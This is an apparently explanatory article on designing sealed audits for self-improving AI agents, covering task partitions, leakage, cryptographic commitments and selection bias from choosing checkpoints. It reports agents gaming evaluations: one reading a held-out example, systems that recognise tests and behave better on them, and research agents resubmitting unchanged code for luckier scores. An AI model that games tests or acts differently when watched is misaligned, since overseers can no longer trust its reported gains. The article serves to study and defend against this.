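# Sealed audits for self-improving AI systems: what counts as leakage and how to treat results after a breach

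## Self-improvement loops and why their audits are sealed

A self-improvement loop uses an AI system's outputs or experience to propose changes to that system, score them and keep some of them. The system is often an agent, meaning a language model together with the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it carry out tasks. When the improved system produces further improvements, researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

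A sealed audit is a test of a self-improving system whose tasks, labels and scores cannot reach the improvement loop, or the people steering it, until the version to test and the method of analysis are fixed. It should show whether an improvement holds on tasks that had no part in producing it. The field has no agreed standard for these audits. Authors use words like "held-out" and "private" for tests with quite different roles, and some of those tests cannot show whether an improvement holds on such tasks.

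### How a loop works

The loop proposes a changed version of the system (the candidate), scores it on some tasks, and applies a rule to decide whether the candidate replaces the current version (the incumbent). This replacement is called a promotion. The next round starts from whichever version is kept. The loop also saves copies of the system (checkpoints) as it runs.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a working case, AIDE². It improves an agent that writes and tunes code for machine-learning and algorithm problems. In each round a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the code of the incumbent. The rewritten agent works through a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed budget in dollars for each, and hands in one solution per task. Its grade is the average score of those solutions on private data:

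$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\hat{x}_t)$$

Here $a$ is the candidate, $T$ the number of tasks, $\hat{x}_t$ the solution it returned for task $t$, and $r_t$ the private score on that task. A candidate replaces the incumbent if its grade is higher. In eight days the loop proposed 99 candidates and promoted seven, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

AIDE² changes only the code around the model, while other loops change more. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) allows changes to the prompt, code, tools, training procedure or model weights. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) adds persistent memory and the logic that coordinates the parts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates updates to the underlying model from updates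 to the scaffold around it.

A change matters to an audit if it persists, because anything that carries over from one round to the next can also carry information the loop has gained about a test. Examples include weights, a line in a memory file, or a helper script that handles one awkward task. Auditors therefore can't judge a candidate's independence by looking only at its current code. They need to examine its lineage, meaning the candidate together with the versions, memories, caches and decisions it inherits from.

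### Dividing the tasks by role

When a self-improvement loop uses a score to choose which versions to keep, that score is weak evidence that the kept versions are better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proves that even a loop whose proposals improve nothing can report a rising score. The paper also collects cases from real loops. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a loop for coding agents, raised accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search, while the frozen agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two outside benchmarks. The task sets differ in difficulty, so the gap between these gains is not a clean measure of overfitting, but the search score alone would have greatly overstated the agent's improvement on other tasks. In a robotics loop, accepted changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds.

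The usual remedy is to use separate sets of tasks for different purposes. In a hypothetical example, a team runs a coding agent that rewrites its own file search, editor and test script, while the underlying model stays the same. The loop saves 20 checkpoints over the run. Besides the tasks the loop uses every day, the team keeps two sets of 400 tasks each, partition A for the audit and partition B in reserve.

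| Partition | What it is for | Who may see it, and when | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Learning and debugging | The loop and the team, at any time | Practice tasks with full logs |
| Selection | Comparing candidates, choosing a checkpoint, deciding when to stop | The promotion rule and the team, during the run | Tasks that rank the 20 checkpoints |
| Audit | Measuring one frozen candidate | Nobody who steers the loop, until the candidate and the analysis are final | A |
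| Confirmation | Testing a frozen candidate afresh after an earlier result has become exploratory | As for the audit, and only if the need arises | B |

The first three rows follow Lonkar, who calls the selection partition the validation partition. Lonkar lets the candidate generator use development tasks freely. The team may use validation tasks to compare designs, but repeated use disqualifies them as a final test. The audit tasks stay closed until the team has committed to the candidate, the version it competes against, the metrics, the margins and the analysis. If the team then uses an audit result to modify the candidate, the sample is no longer fresh for the modified version. Testing that version requires either a new sample or a statistical method that accounts for the reuse. Lonkar has no separate name for the new sample, but "confirmation partition" describes its purpose. Lonkar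 supports these rules with statistical argument and a simulation, but has not tried them on a running agent.

Wu and colleagues set much the same requirement in a broader 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the test tasks must be sealed, and nobody may have used them to select changes, checkpoints or hyperparameters (settings that a person or a search chooses from outside the training). Checkpoints belong on that list because a test can be invisible to the agent throughout the run and still fail the requirement if someone uses its scores afterwards to decide which of 20 checkpoints to report.

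Sealing therefore has to cover people as well as software. Suppose an engineer sees the scores on A and suggests running the loop longer from checkpoint 14. The agent has read no forbidden files, but the scores on A now influence the search. Lonkar makes the general point that a team must control how test results are used to make candidates, not just label a dataset a test set.

### Hidden gates

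AIDE² uses a private grade to pick the winner of every round, and the agent that writes the next version reads that grade first. The agent under revision works from a public score and never sees the private data. The private grade is therefore a hidden gate, meaning a test that the system cannot see but whose result decides promotions. Hidden gates are useful because an agent cannot tune its solutions directly to a score it never receives, but they are part of selection and so are not audits.

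Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the private grades cannot by themselves establish generalization beyond candidate selection, and they ran a separate test on four outside benchmarks that had never influenced the run. These covered programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research codebases and weather forecasting. The final version, from step 85, matched or beat a human-engineered agent on all four, which is good evidence that the loop's gains were not confined to its own tasks. But on two of the four, the version from step 47 scored higher than the final one. If the team had switched to the step-47 version because of those scores, the benchmarks would have become selection data for that choice, and they would have needed another test to confirm it.

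A self-improvement loop can have both a gate and an audit. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a protected gate controls which changes enter the system, and the audit uses a separate sealed set that is excluded from the evaluations that guide the run.

### Exploratory and confirmatory results

A confirmatory result comes from data that had no part in forming the candidate or the claim, analyzed by a rule the team fixed beforehand. An exploratory result may suggest a claim but cannot count as an independent test of it. The difference lies in how the team produced the result, so readers cannot tell the two apart from the number alone.

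Suppose checkpoint 14 solves 248 of the 400 tasks in A, or 62%. If the team chose checkpoint 14 on the selection partition, froze it, wrote down the comparison it would make and only then opened A, the 62% is confirmatory. If the team instead ran all 20 checkpoints on A and found that checkpoint 14 scored highest, the same 62% is exploratory, because the team used A to choose the checkpoint. That result is a good reason to test checkpoint 14 on B, but it does not replace that test.

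A claim can be contaminated even when the candidate is clean. If the team freezes checkpoint 14 properly, opens A, and then notices that most of the gain is on database tasks, the claim that the agent has improved at database work comes from A, so it also needs fresh tasks. The original comparison remains confirmatory because the team wrote it down in advance.

None of this makes an exploratory result false. Most useful findings start as one.

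### Breaches and leaks

A breach of a sealed audit is a failure of isolation that makes leakage possible. Leakage occurs when information from the audit partition influences a candidate, a choice among candidates or the claim under test. When something goes wrong, each needs to be established separately. In *RSI-Opt* (2026), for example, tool-call records show that an agent read the description of an example designated as held out. This is a breach whether or not the description shaped any later design.

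In the invented case, a wrong folder permission might let the agent list the task files of A while it works on checkpoint 9. The team can prove this with an access log. If a tool in checkpoint 10 then contains a special rule for a code repository that occurs only in A, the team has evidence of a leak. Usually the evidence will be less clear, because A can also influence a model's weights or an engineer's hunch, and logs don't record either. A team can therefore be certain of a breach without ever finding out whether anything leaked, and it still has to decide how far to trust the score on A.

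A test can also mislead without any leak, for example when its grader makes the same errors as the judge that guided the loop. Chen and colleagues treat this as a different problem from the separation of tasks.

### How often studies keep a separate test

Chen and colleagues measured how far published work meets the requirement. They searched the preprint server arXiv for records up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract contains "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) or a close variant. The search returned 173 records, 106 of them posted since 1 September. They included the 114 studies that ran a loop, reported an experiment on the outcome and claimed an improvement, and they did not exclude failed loops. Of the 114, 90 call their own loop or system RSI, and the main rates are for these 90.

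The relevant item is whether the final evaluation was independent of the loop's choices. The codes for the 90 studies are as follows.

| Relation of the evaluation tasks to the loop | Studies |
|---|---|
| Played no part in any selection | 54 |
| Partial: also served for some selection | 14 |
| Partial: only some of the headline result is held out | 5 |
| Partial: the paper does not state the relation | 8 |
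| No evaluation beyond the development tasks | 9 |

In this table, 54 of 90 studies (60%) report evaluation tasks that played no part in selection, and only this figure corresponds to the sealed-test requirement. A broader count, of studies that report an evaluation at least partly held out, gives 81 of 90 (90%), but it includes eight papers that don't state how their evaluation tasks relate to selection.

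What a reader can still do with a result coded partial depends on the reason for the code. Where the evaluation tasks also served for selection, the authors typically chose a checkpoint by its score on those tasks or reported the best score they observed. A well-known example outside the 90 is ADAS, a system that searches for agent designs. Wu and colleagues list it as having separate validation and test tasks, but Chen and colleagues found that its authors had used test accuracy to pick the agents for their transfer experiments, so the test set is no longer an independent check on those agents. Where only part of the headline result is held out, that part can still serve as evidence if the authors report it separately. Where a paper doesn't say whether its evaluation tasks were held out, the authors could perhaps settle the matter in one sentence, but a reader can't infer the answer.

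Even 60% is probably too high. An AI assistant proposed the first codes for every paper. A human coder who had not seen those codes then coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled disagreements from the full texts. One study turned out to be ineligible, which left 29. Among the 22 of these that call their own loop RSI, 45% had evaluation tasks that played no part in selection. The figure for all 29 was 41% (95% interval 26% to 59%), compared with 66% in the AI-assisted first pass. Outside the sample, where no person individually checked the codes on this item, the rate was 64%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the census overstates independence from selection. The sample is small, so 45% is also a rough figure, but "about half, possibly fewer" is a safer summary than 60%.

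This item was also hard to code consistently. The first pass and the human coder gave the same code to only 50% of the sampled studies when all the categories were used. Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 means coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agree perfectly. Agreement was 67% and kappa 0.36 when the item was reduced to a yes-or-no question about whether the tasks played no part in any selection. On whether a study had audited repeated runs of its loop, the same two codings agreed in 97% of cases, with a kappa of 0.87.

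Across all items, the third reader sided with the human coder in 174 of 177 disagreements, so much of the problem lay in the AI-assisted pass and not only in vague papers. Only one coder assigned the later codes for why a separation is partial, so the split into 14, 5 and 8 studies is best read as a first estimate.

Chen and colleagues recommend that authors state whether they used any reported test for selection, checkpoint choice or tuning, and whether the reported checkpoint was the final one, one named in advance, or the best they saw. In 11 of the 90 studies, the reported checkpoint was the one that scored best on the reported benchmark.

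## Setting up the audit: partitions, frozen choices and access records

Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE) gives rules for partitions, freezing and logging, and other evaluations show how to group tasks, hash files and lock data. Together they give nine steps, in order: state the claim, choose the unit that must stay together, remove near-duplicates, draw the partitions, set aside the reserve, fix the rules, freeze the candidate, run the audit and release the scores. The first six come before the loop starts, because choices made later can reflect what the loop has already produced.

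### Stating the claim

The team states its claim first because the claim determines which tasks belong in the audit. If the team claims that its agent has become better at fixing bugs in repositories new to the agent, the audit needs unseen repositories. If the claim covers only new bugs in the team's own repositories, the audit needs new bugs, but the same repositories can appear in both the development and audit sets. A team that doesn't specify its claim in advance can later choose whichever version the results support.

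EGE requires the team to name at least one primary objective, on which the candidate must beat the incumbent, and a list of protected capabilities, on which the candidate must not fall too far below a fixed reference version. The reference stays fixed because small losses that are each tolerable against the previous version can add up over many promotions.

The claim also determines what the team has to save. As Chen and colleagues explain, the team needs a single comparison to claim that the final system is better than the initial one, but it needs audited scores from several rounds to claim that gains accumulated over the run.

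### Choosing the unit that must stay together

Tasks often come in families, such as ten bugs from one repository, several questions about one document, or everything a user asked in one session. If the team assigns tasks to partitions one at a time (splitting by row), nearly every family ends up on both sides. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, give the expected share of test tasks that have a relative in the training data:

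$$1-(1-s)^{V-1}$$

Here $V$ is the number of tasks per family and $s$ is the share of all tasks that go to training. Each of a test task's $V-1$ relatives stays out of training with probability $1-s$, and the test task is clean only if all of them do. In the invented case, with ten tasks per repository and 40% of all tasks in development, the share of test tasks that aren't clean is $1-0.6^9$, or 99%. About 396 of the 400 tasks in A would come from a repository that the loop had also used in development.

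Sadab and Sakhawat also measured how the choice of split affected results in their own data, which paired 4,206 Bangla sentences with emoji summaries from eight language models. A classifier scored 0.630 on macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy averaged over classes) when the data were split by row, and 0.598 when each sentence's eight summaries were kept together. A different language model ranked first under each split.

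The right unit for splitting the data is not always obvious. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and keeps a memory of earlier work. The original leakage tests found no Oracle sources or source–target pairs that crossed the split. But many Oracle snippets shared a PostgreSQL reference, which the grader used to judge the agent's output. Of the 367 test units, 264 (72%) had a reference that also occurred in training.

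This overlap explained most of the apparent learning. Memory raised the average score by 0.015 on the full test set (95% interval 0.004 to 0.025), but by only 0.002 on the 103 units with an unseen reference (−0.008 to 0.011). A simple program that copied the PostgreSQL reference of the most similar training source scored 0.222, while no version of the agent scored above 0.163. A coding agent would have the same problem if two repositories contained the same library, so that one patch fixed a bug in both.

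Groups can also be too broad. When Grynets and colleagues tried to keep both references and documentation families together, 96% of their pairs fell into a single group, leaving almost nothing to split. They instead grouped by reference alone and accepted that related topics would still appear on both sides of the split. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes another compromise, a split by repository that puts one repository, nearly half the suite, on both sides. Of the 109 held-out code-generation tasks, 47 come from that repository and 62 from repositories absent from training. A team using such a split should report results for the two groups separately, because only the 62 tasks are evidence about performance on new repositories.

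### Removing near-duplicates and drawing the partitions

Grouping by repository misses copies under other names, such as forks. The team has to deal with these before the draw, because otherwise copies of the same code may land on both sides of the split. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) gives a usable rule for software packages, which is to merge or remove those with the same name and version, the same archive hash, or highly similar code, then split by whole package. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

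Text matching finds only close copies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search for eight-token sequences shared between training data and benchmarks, and notes that the search misses paraphrased or translated items. According to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), standard decontamination removes few semantic duplicates, which are tasks with the same content in different words. Somebody should therefore also read the matches closest in meaning. Even then, a team can't promise that A contains no unrecognized variant of a development task.

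Nobody should be able to choose which side of the partition a group of tasks goes to. In one of the splits in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL*, a program hashes each group's identifier together with a fixed extra string (a salt) and uses the result to assign the group to a side. The same content always goes to the same side, and anyone with the salt can repeat the split. In a sealed audit, the salt therefore has to stay secret during the run, or someone could use it to work out which tasks are in A. This precaution is inferred from how the method works, not taken from a published rule.

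The team should draw the reserve, B, in the same operation as A. If it waits until something goes wrong with A, the loop may already have used the remaining tasks, and newly collected ones may be easier or harder. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies of a language model tuned for longevity research, offers a precedent. Its plan for the third study fixed separate replication and test rows, both sealed until after the freeze.

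### Fixing the rules

The written plan specifies the rule for picking the checkpoint, the condition that ends the run, the metric, the margin and the analysis, because each choice left open gives the team another chance to get a favorable result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) likewise requires selection and stopping procedures to be registered before a research agent runs.

Even the choice of average can decide the result. When Grynets and colleagues reran their agent on data regrouped by reference, memory raised the score by 0.029 with tasks weighted equally, but by 0.005 with references weighted equally, and the interval for the smaller figure included zero. One reference, shared by 42 of the 374 test tasks, accounted for 88% of the larger figure. A team can defend either average, but only if it chose that average beforehand.

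EGE states its acceptance rule in terms of the true difference $\Delta_r$ between the candidate and its comparator on metric $r$:

$$\Delta_r \ge \delta_r \ \text{ for at least one primary objective}, \qquad \Delta_r \ge -\epsilon_r \ \text{ for every protected capability}$$

The margin $\delta_r$ is the smallest gain that matters in practice, and $\epsilon_r$ is the largest loss the team will tolerate. The candidate must also pass mandatory checks, such as those on tool permissions, and a high score can't make up for failing one. Since nobody knows the true differences, the team applies the rule to lower confidence bounds. A candidate may then be neither accepted nor shown to be worse. Lonkar calls this result inconclusive, so the incumbent stays, and the team may collect more data only if the plan already provided for it or the statistical method allows repeated looks at the data.

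A realistic margin depends on how much information the tasks carry, and related tasks carry less than their number suggests. With $m$ tasks from each source and a correlation $\rho$ between results from the same source, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated $\rho$ on two benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 repositories, the median across 129 submitted systems was 0.034. For GSM-Symbolic, which varies the wording and numbers of school math problems, a pilot gave 0.74. If A holds ten tasks from each of 40 repositories, its 400 tasks would be equivalent to about 306 independent ones at $\rho = 0.034$ and 52 at $\rho = 0.74$. For a score near 60%, the 95% interval would be roughly ±5.5 points in the first case and ±13 in the second.

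For a comparison between two versions, the relevant quantity is how strongly the differences between them cluster, which the team can estimate on the selection partition. Lonkar's sample-size condition, which makes worst-case assumptions and allows for grader error, requires many thousands of observations.

The plan needs protection against unrecorded edits. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which tests AI models against market prices, uses one hash to cover the plan, the configuration files and the analysis code. The lock on the test prices checks that hash, and later changes go into a dated log that nobody can overwrite.

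However, a hash doesn't prove when it was made. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) acknowledges that its published hashes show that the files are unchanged, but not when they were frozen. *What Does a Harness Repair?* has the same problem, because only a private repository records the time. A team can avoid this by publishing the hash, or lodging it with an outsider, before the run begins.

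### Proving that the sample came first

A team may need to show that it fixed A in advance without revealing what is in it. The tool for this is a commitment scheme, the cryptographic counterpart of a sealed envelope. In the notation of *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), with $r$ for the random value:

$$com = \text{Commit}(m; r)$$

The auditor combines a message $m$, here the list of tasks in A, with the random value $r$ and publishes the result, $com$. Later the auditor reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute $com$ to check them. The scheme is hiding if $com$ reveals nothing about $m$, so publishing it early doesn't help the loop. It is binding if nobody can feasibly open the same $com$ to a different list, so the auditor can't swap hard tasks for easy ones after seeing the results. Without $r$, an outsider could guess likely lists, hash each one and look for a match.

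A and B need separate commitments because opening a shared one for A would also expose B. For the same reason, the salt has to stay secret until the team has finished with both. A commitment can't show that the draw was fair, since an auditor could commit to a hand-picked list. This is a good reason to have someone with no stake in the score make the draw.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, uses commitments against a different problem: a system that recognizes tests and behaves better on them. In this design the auditor draws a random subset of the system's ordinary tasks, publishes a commitment to the subset before the first task arrives, scores those tasks afterwards and then reveals the list.

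deVadoss proves that the failure rate in the subset is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use. The chance of wrongly certifying a system whose true failure rate is at or above the permitted threshold also stays within the chosen error level. The proof assumes that the commitment is hiding and binding, and that the system acts only on public information and what it has observed so far. It must also be possible to score the tasks after the fact, without the system noticing when it acts. deVadoss adds that the scorer must be independent, because a company that controls the scoring can corrupt the result at its source.

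Sealing the audit sample greatly reduces the calculated chance that a system with too high a failure rate passes. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 5%, the true rate is 6% and the audit covers 400 tasks. A system that recognizes every audit task, and fails 60% less often on those tasks, passes with probability 0.743, compared with 0.002 if the sample is sealed. These figures come from a synthetic model, not tests of a real system.

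A partition like A doesn't provide this guarantee by itself. It contains only audit tasks, so an agent that can tell test tasks from real work may behave differently on all 400. The commitment proves that A came first, but to prevent the agent from recognizing the audit tasks, the team would also have to hide them among ordinary ones.

### Freezing the candidate and logging access

When the run ends, the team uses the checkpoint rule to pick the candidate, then hashes everything that can affect its behavior, including code, prompts, tools, memory files, model version and settings. Without this step, somebody could repair the candidate halfway through the audit, and the score would combine results from different versions.

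*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design algorithms, keeps only the agent's source code after four hours of work and discards trained weights, cached state and notes. An evaluator frozen before the first run then computes the final metric. This prevents agents from scoring their attempts on that metric, but the paper acknowledges that an agent may still have seen some of the data used to compute it. If an agent depends on its memory, removing that memory would make it a different system, so the team has to hash the memory and keep the tasks sealed by other means.

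Lonkar calls a candidate evidence-governed if the team froze it before drawing the audit sample, tested it on fresh observations that played no part in building or tuning it, and used metrics, margins and mandatory checks set in advance. A team that draws A before the run doesn't strictly meet the first condition, but the candidate is just as independent of A if the seal holds. Drawing late is safer because nobody can leak a sample that doesn't exist yet, although the pool it comes from still needs a seal. A team that draws early needs an access log to show that the seal held.

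The left column below gives the fields that Lonkar asks for. The uses on the right are inferences.

| Field in the log | What the team can settle with it later |
|---|---|
| Candidate evaluated | Which version and lineage the score belongs to |
| Audit instances used | Which tasks are no longer unopened |
| Evaluator version | Whether two scores are comparable |
| Scoring rubric | Whether the standard changed between audits |
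| Whether any result reached the candidate generator | Whether the sample is still fresh for later candidates |

Software can fill in the first four fields. The last field also depends on what people said to each other, so somebody has to ask them. It makes sense to also record when each read happened and which account made it, and to test before the run that the agent's account can't open A. Lonkar also wants a permanent controller to number every audit and never reset the count after a rejection, so that failed attempts stay on record.

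In one condition of Lonkar's simulation, the grader overrated candidates by 0.25. A rule that ignored this error accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while EGE, which corrects for grader error with a separate calibration sample, accepted no harmful candidates. Because the simulation's samples were fresh and independent by design, the results support the correction for grader error, but they don't test whether the partitions and the log would keep information out of a real loop.

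### Running the audit, including intermediate checkpoints

Some runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents in software that changes while they work, determines whether a run was valid before judging whether the agent succeeded. A run is invalid if the test environment was faulty, but it counts as a failure if the agent used up its allowed actions. Without a rule like this, a team can call failed runs invalid and repeat them, while keeping the passes.

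To claim that gains accumulated, the team also needs audit scores for earlier checkpoints, at rounds named in the plan. If checkpoint 10 is scored while the loop is still running, the score could leak and influence what the loop does at checkpoint 11. The simplest remedy is to save read-only copies of these checkpoints and run them on A after the loop has ended.

Sometimes the team can't wait until the whole run is over to do the audit, for example because a provider is about to withdraw the underlying model. A separate service can then audit an isolated copy of the system early and keep the scores encrypted until the run ends. It should also hide indirect signals, such as an alert when a score drops.

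The copies of the agent used in the audit must not learn from it. Grynets and colleagues loaded snapshots of the agent's memory and strategy into the evaluation as read-only files and never wrote the results back. If results were written back, the agent could see a task at one checkpoint and remember it at the next.

Their experience is also a reason to save more than scores. Records of the agent's state showed that it switched strategy on every task at once at the fifth checkpoint, and that a single stored example began to serve 97% of the test units at the seventh. The scores alone looked like steady learning, rising from 0.141 to 0.155 over the seven checkpoints.

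The auditor should release the scores together, once every planned run is complete, because a partial release lets people adjust the remaining runs. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed public exams of language models, would also publish the tasks and scoring code afterwards so that others can check the results. However, publishing the tasks exposes them to every later self-improvement loop.

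### A one-page protocol for the coding agent

The figures below are illustrative. They assume a cleaned pool of 2,000 bug-fixing tasks, ten from each of 200 repositories.

1. Claim: in repositories new to the loop, the chosen checkpoint solves more tasks than the version that started the run. It must not break working code noticeably more often, and it must need no new permissions.
2. Unit: the repository, together with its forks and any repository that shares a reference patch.
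3. Duplicates: before the draw, the team merges or removes matching and near-identical code, and a reviewer reads the closest remaining matches by meaning.
4. Draw: an auditor with no role in the run sorts the repositories by salted hash and assigns 80 to development, 40 to selection, 40 to A and 40 to B.
5. Reserve: only the auditor's account can open A or B. B stays closed unless the team needs a fresh confirmation.
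6. Commitments: before the first round, the auditor publishes separate commitments to A, B and the salt. The team publishes a hash of this plan and the analysis code.
7. Stopping rule: the loop ends after 20 checkpoints or when its budget runs out, whichever comes first.
8. Checkpoint rule: the highest score on the selection partition wins, and the earlier checkpoint wins a tie.
9. Metric and margin: both versions attempt each task in A once. The lower 95% confidence bound (one-sided) on the gain in tasks solved must be at least 3 percentage points. The same kind of bound must rule out a rise of more than 3 points in the share of tasks where the agent breaks working code.
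10. Analysis: the auditor compares the versions task by task and resamples whole repositories to get the bounds. If the versions disagree on a fifth of the tasks and the design effect is 1.3, the agent needs a net gain of about 29 tasks to pass.
11. Freeze: the team hashes both versions, including memory and settings, and gives the hashes to the auditor.
12. Audit: the auditor checks all the hashes, then runs both versions in clean, isolated copies and discards anything they write to memory. After a server fault both versions repeat the task. A timeout counts as a failure.
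13. Curve: after the loop has ended, the auditor also runs checkpoints 5, 10, 15 and 20 on A. These scores describe the run and can't replace the checkpoint chosen in step 8.
14. Log: every read of A or B gets an entry with Lonkar's five fields, the time and the account.
15. Release: when all runs are complete, the auditor opens the commitment to A and releases the main comparison first, then the curve. The team publishes every departure from this plan, and the auditor logs who received the scores.

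## Why audit scores must not choose checkpoints or stop the search

In the protocol for the coding agent, the team chooses the checkpoint using scores on the selection partition and ends the run when a fixed budget is spent. Scores on A influence neither decision. If they did, the reported score would tend to be too high, even if nobody cheated and the agent never saw a task from A. Each score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, so keeping the version that scores highest on A favors versions that were lucky on A.

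### A loop that improves nothing

Chen and colleagues work out the size of this effect for a null loop, meaning one whose proposals are never better than the system they would replace. The loop scores its starting version $s_0$ and $N$ proposals on a fixed set of tasks, and promotes a proposal whenever it outscores the incumbent. The score $r$ of a version $c$ is its true performance $u$ plus an error $e$:

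$$r(c) = u(c) + e(c)$$

The proposition assumes that $u$ is the same for every version. It also assumes that the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected number of promotions is then

$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i}$$

This comes to 2.9 promotions for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. The incumbent is always the version with the luckiest score so far, so a proposal replaces it only if its error is larger than all the earlier ones. The chance of this is one in 2 for the first proposal and one in 11 for the tenth. Most promotions therefore come early, and the score curve looks like that of a system that learns quickly and then levels off.

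If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in the reported score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(S_{\text{final}}) - r(s_0)\right] = \sigma\, m_{N+1}$$

where $S_{\text{final}}$ is the last incumbent and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables. After 99 proposals the false gain averages 2.51 standard deviations. It depends on how many candidates the loop has scored, not on how many rounds it has run.

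AIDE² promoted seven of its 99 proposals. Under the null model, 99 useless proposals would produce seven or more promotions in about 11% of runs, so the number of promotions is weak evidence of progress. The main evidence for AIDE² is its results on outside benchmarks.

A separate audit of the null loop shows an expected gain of zero if the audit's error averages zero for every version the loop could select. Sealing the tasks makes this condition plausible but doesn't guarantee it. It fails, for example, if the audit's grader is biased toward the same kind of output as the judge that guided the loop. Real loops also depart from the other assumptions. Versions that attempt the same tasks have correlated errors, and a loop that requires a minimum margin promotes versions less often. Chen and colleagues offer the null loop as a reference point, not a bound on what real loops do.

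### Picking the best of 20 checkpoints

A team that picks a checkpoint by its score on A is using A the way the null loop uses its development score. Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a true success rate of 60%. The standard error of one score on 400 tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} = 0.0245$$

or 2.45 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the best checkpoint would look about 4.6 points better than it is.

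In practice the errors are not independent, because every checkpoint attempts the same tasks. If A happens to contain many easy tasks, all 20 scores are too high together, which doesn't change their order. Only the luck that the checkpoints don't share affects the choice. With a correlation $\rho$ between the errors of any two checkpoints, the expected overstatement for the best of $n$ is

$$\sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_n$$

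A correlation of 0.75 halves the overstatement to about 2.3 points. The 0.75 is an assumption for illustration, but a team could estimate its own correlation from the selection partition.

| Equally good checkpoints scored on A | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
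| 20 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 3.1 points |

Going from one checkpoint to five adds more bias to the best audit score than going from 20 to 100, so a team can't dismiss the bias because it compared only a handful.

Twenty checkpoints that all had a true score of 60% would produce a top score of about 62.3% on average. So if the team picked checkpoint 14 as the best of 20, its score of 62% is no evidence that it is better than the others. Running the starting version on the same tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the comparison cancels only the luck that all versions share, and the extra 2.3 points come from luck that differs between versions.

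Real checkpoints differ, so A can be a reasonable guide to which is best. Suppose the true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 2.45 points, the same as the noise, and the errors are independent. The top score will be about 6.5 points above the average. Half of that gap is real, so the team gets a checkpoint that is 3.2 points better than average, with a score that is 3.2 points too high. The team can get a similar benefit by choosing on the selection partition, and A will still give an unbiased score.

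A held-out test can serve as an audit and later be used for selection in the same project. The essay *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* describes an August 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic, in which agents searched for training recipes to correct flaws such as sycophancy in small language models. The researchers tested the top recipe on the leaderboard for each of ten flaws on held-out benchmarks, and it beat the untreated model every time. The benchmarks served as an audit for that claim. The researchers then used the same benchmarks to choose among the leading recipes before trying the winner on larger models. The essay notes that only Petri, a separate test based on multi-turn conversations, was not used in that choice.

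### Stopping at the first good score

A team can also bias its result without comparing checkpoints. Suppose it tests each checkpoint on A as the loop saves it, and ends the run as soon as one passes. The bar is fixed at about 64%, so that a checkpoint with a true rate of 60% has a 5% chance of passing. The final report contains one checkpoint, one score and one test at the 5% level, so it looks like a proper audit.

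If the 20 checkpoints are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

The chance of a false success exceeds one half at the 14th checkpoint. When a checkpoint passes, its score averages about 65%, because only a score above the bar ends the run. Correlated errors reduce the risk, but at a correlation of 0.75 the chance of a false success over 20 checkpoints is still about 22%, more than four times the advertised rate.

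The informal version is more common and harder to correct. An engineer glances at the scores on A after each checkpoint and ends the run when they look good enough. Without a fixed threshold, nobody can calculate the error rate afterwards.

Adding audit tasks until the score looks good is a different mistake, because the candidate stays the same while the sample grows. Suppose checkpoint 14 does not truly beat the bar and fails on A. The team then runs it on B too, pools the 800 tasks and tests again at the 5% level. Testing twice raises the chance of a false success to about 8%. If the team kept adding tasks indefinitely and tested after each batch, even a candidate with no gain would eventually pass. The simplest remedy is to set the number of tasks in advance. Some statistical methods also allow repeated testing, but they require stronger evidence.

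The crudest way to audit again after a disappointing score is to rerun the same version on the same tasks and hope for better luck. In Anthropic's experiment, monitors confirmed 39 attempts at cheating in 1,601 research trajectories, and *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* reports that the most common tactic was to resubmit unchanged code for a luckier score. One recipe that relied on this reached the top three of a leaderboard, although none of the confirmed cheats were among the reported methods.

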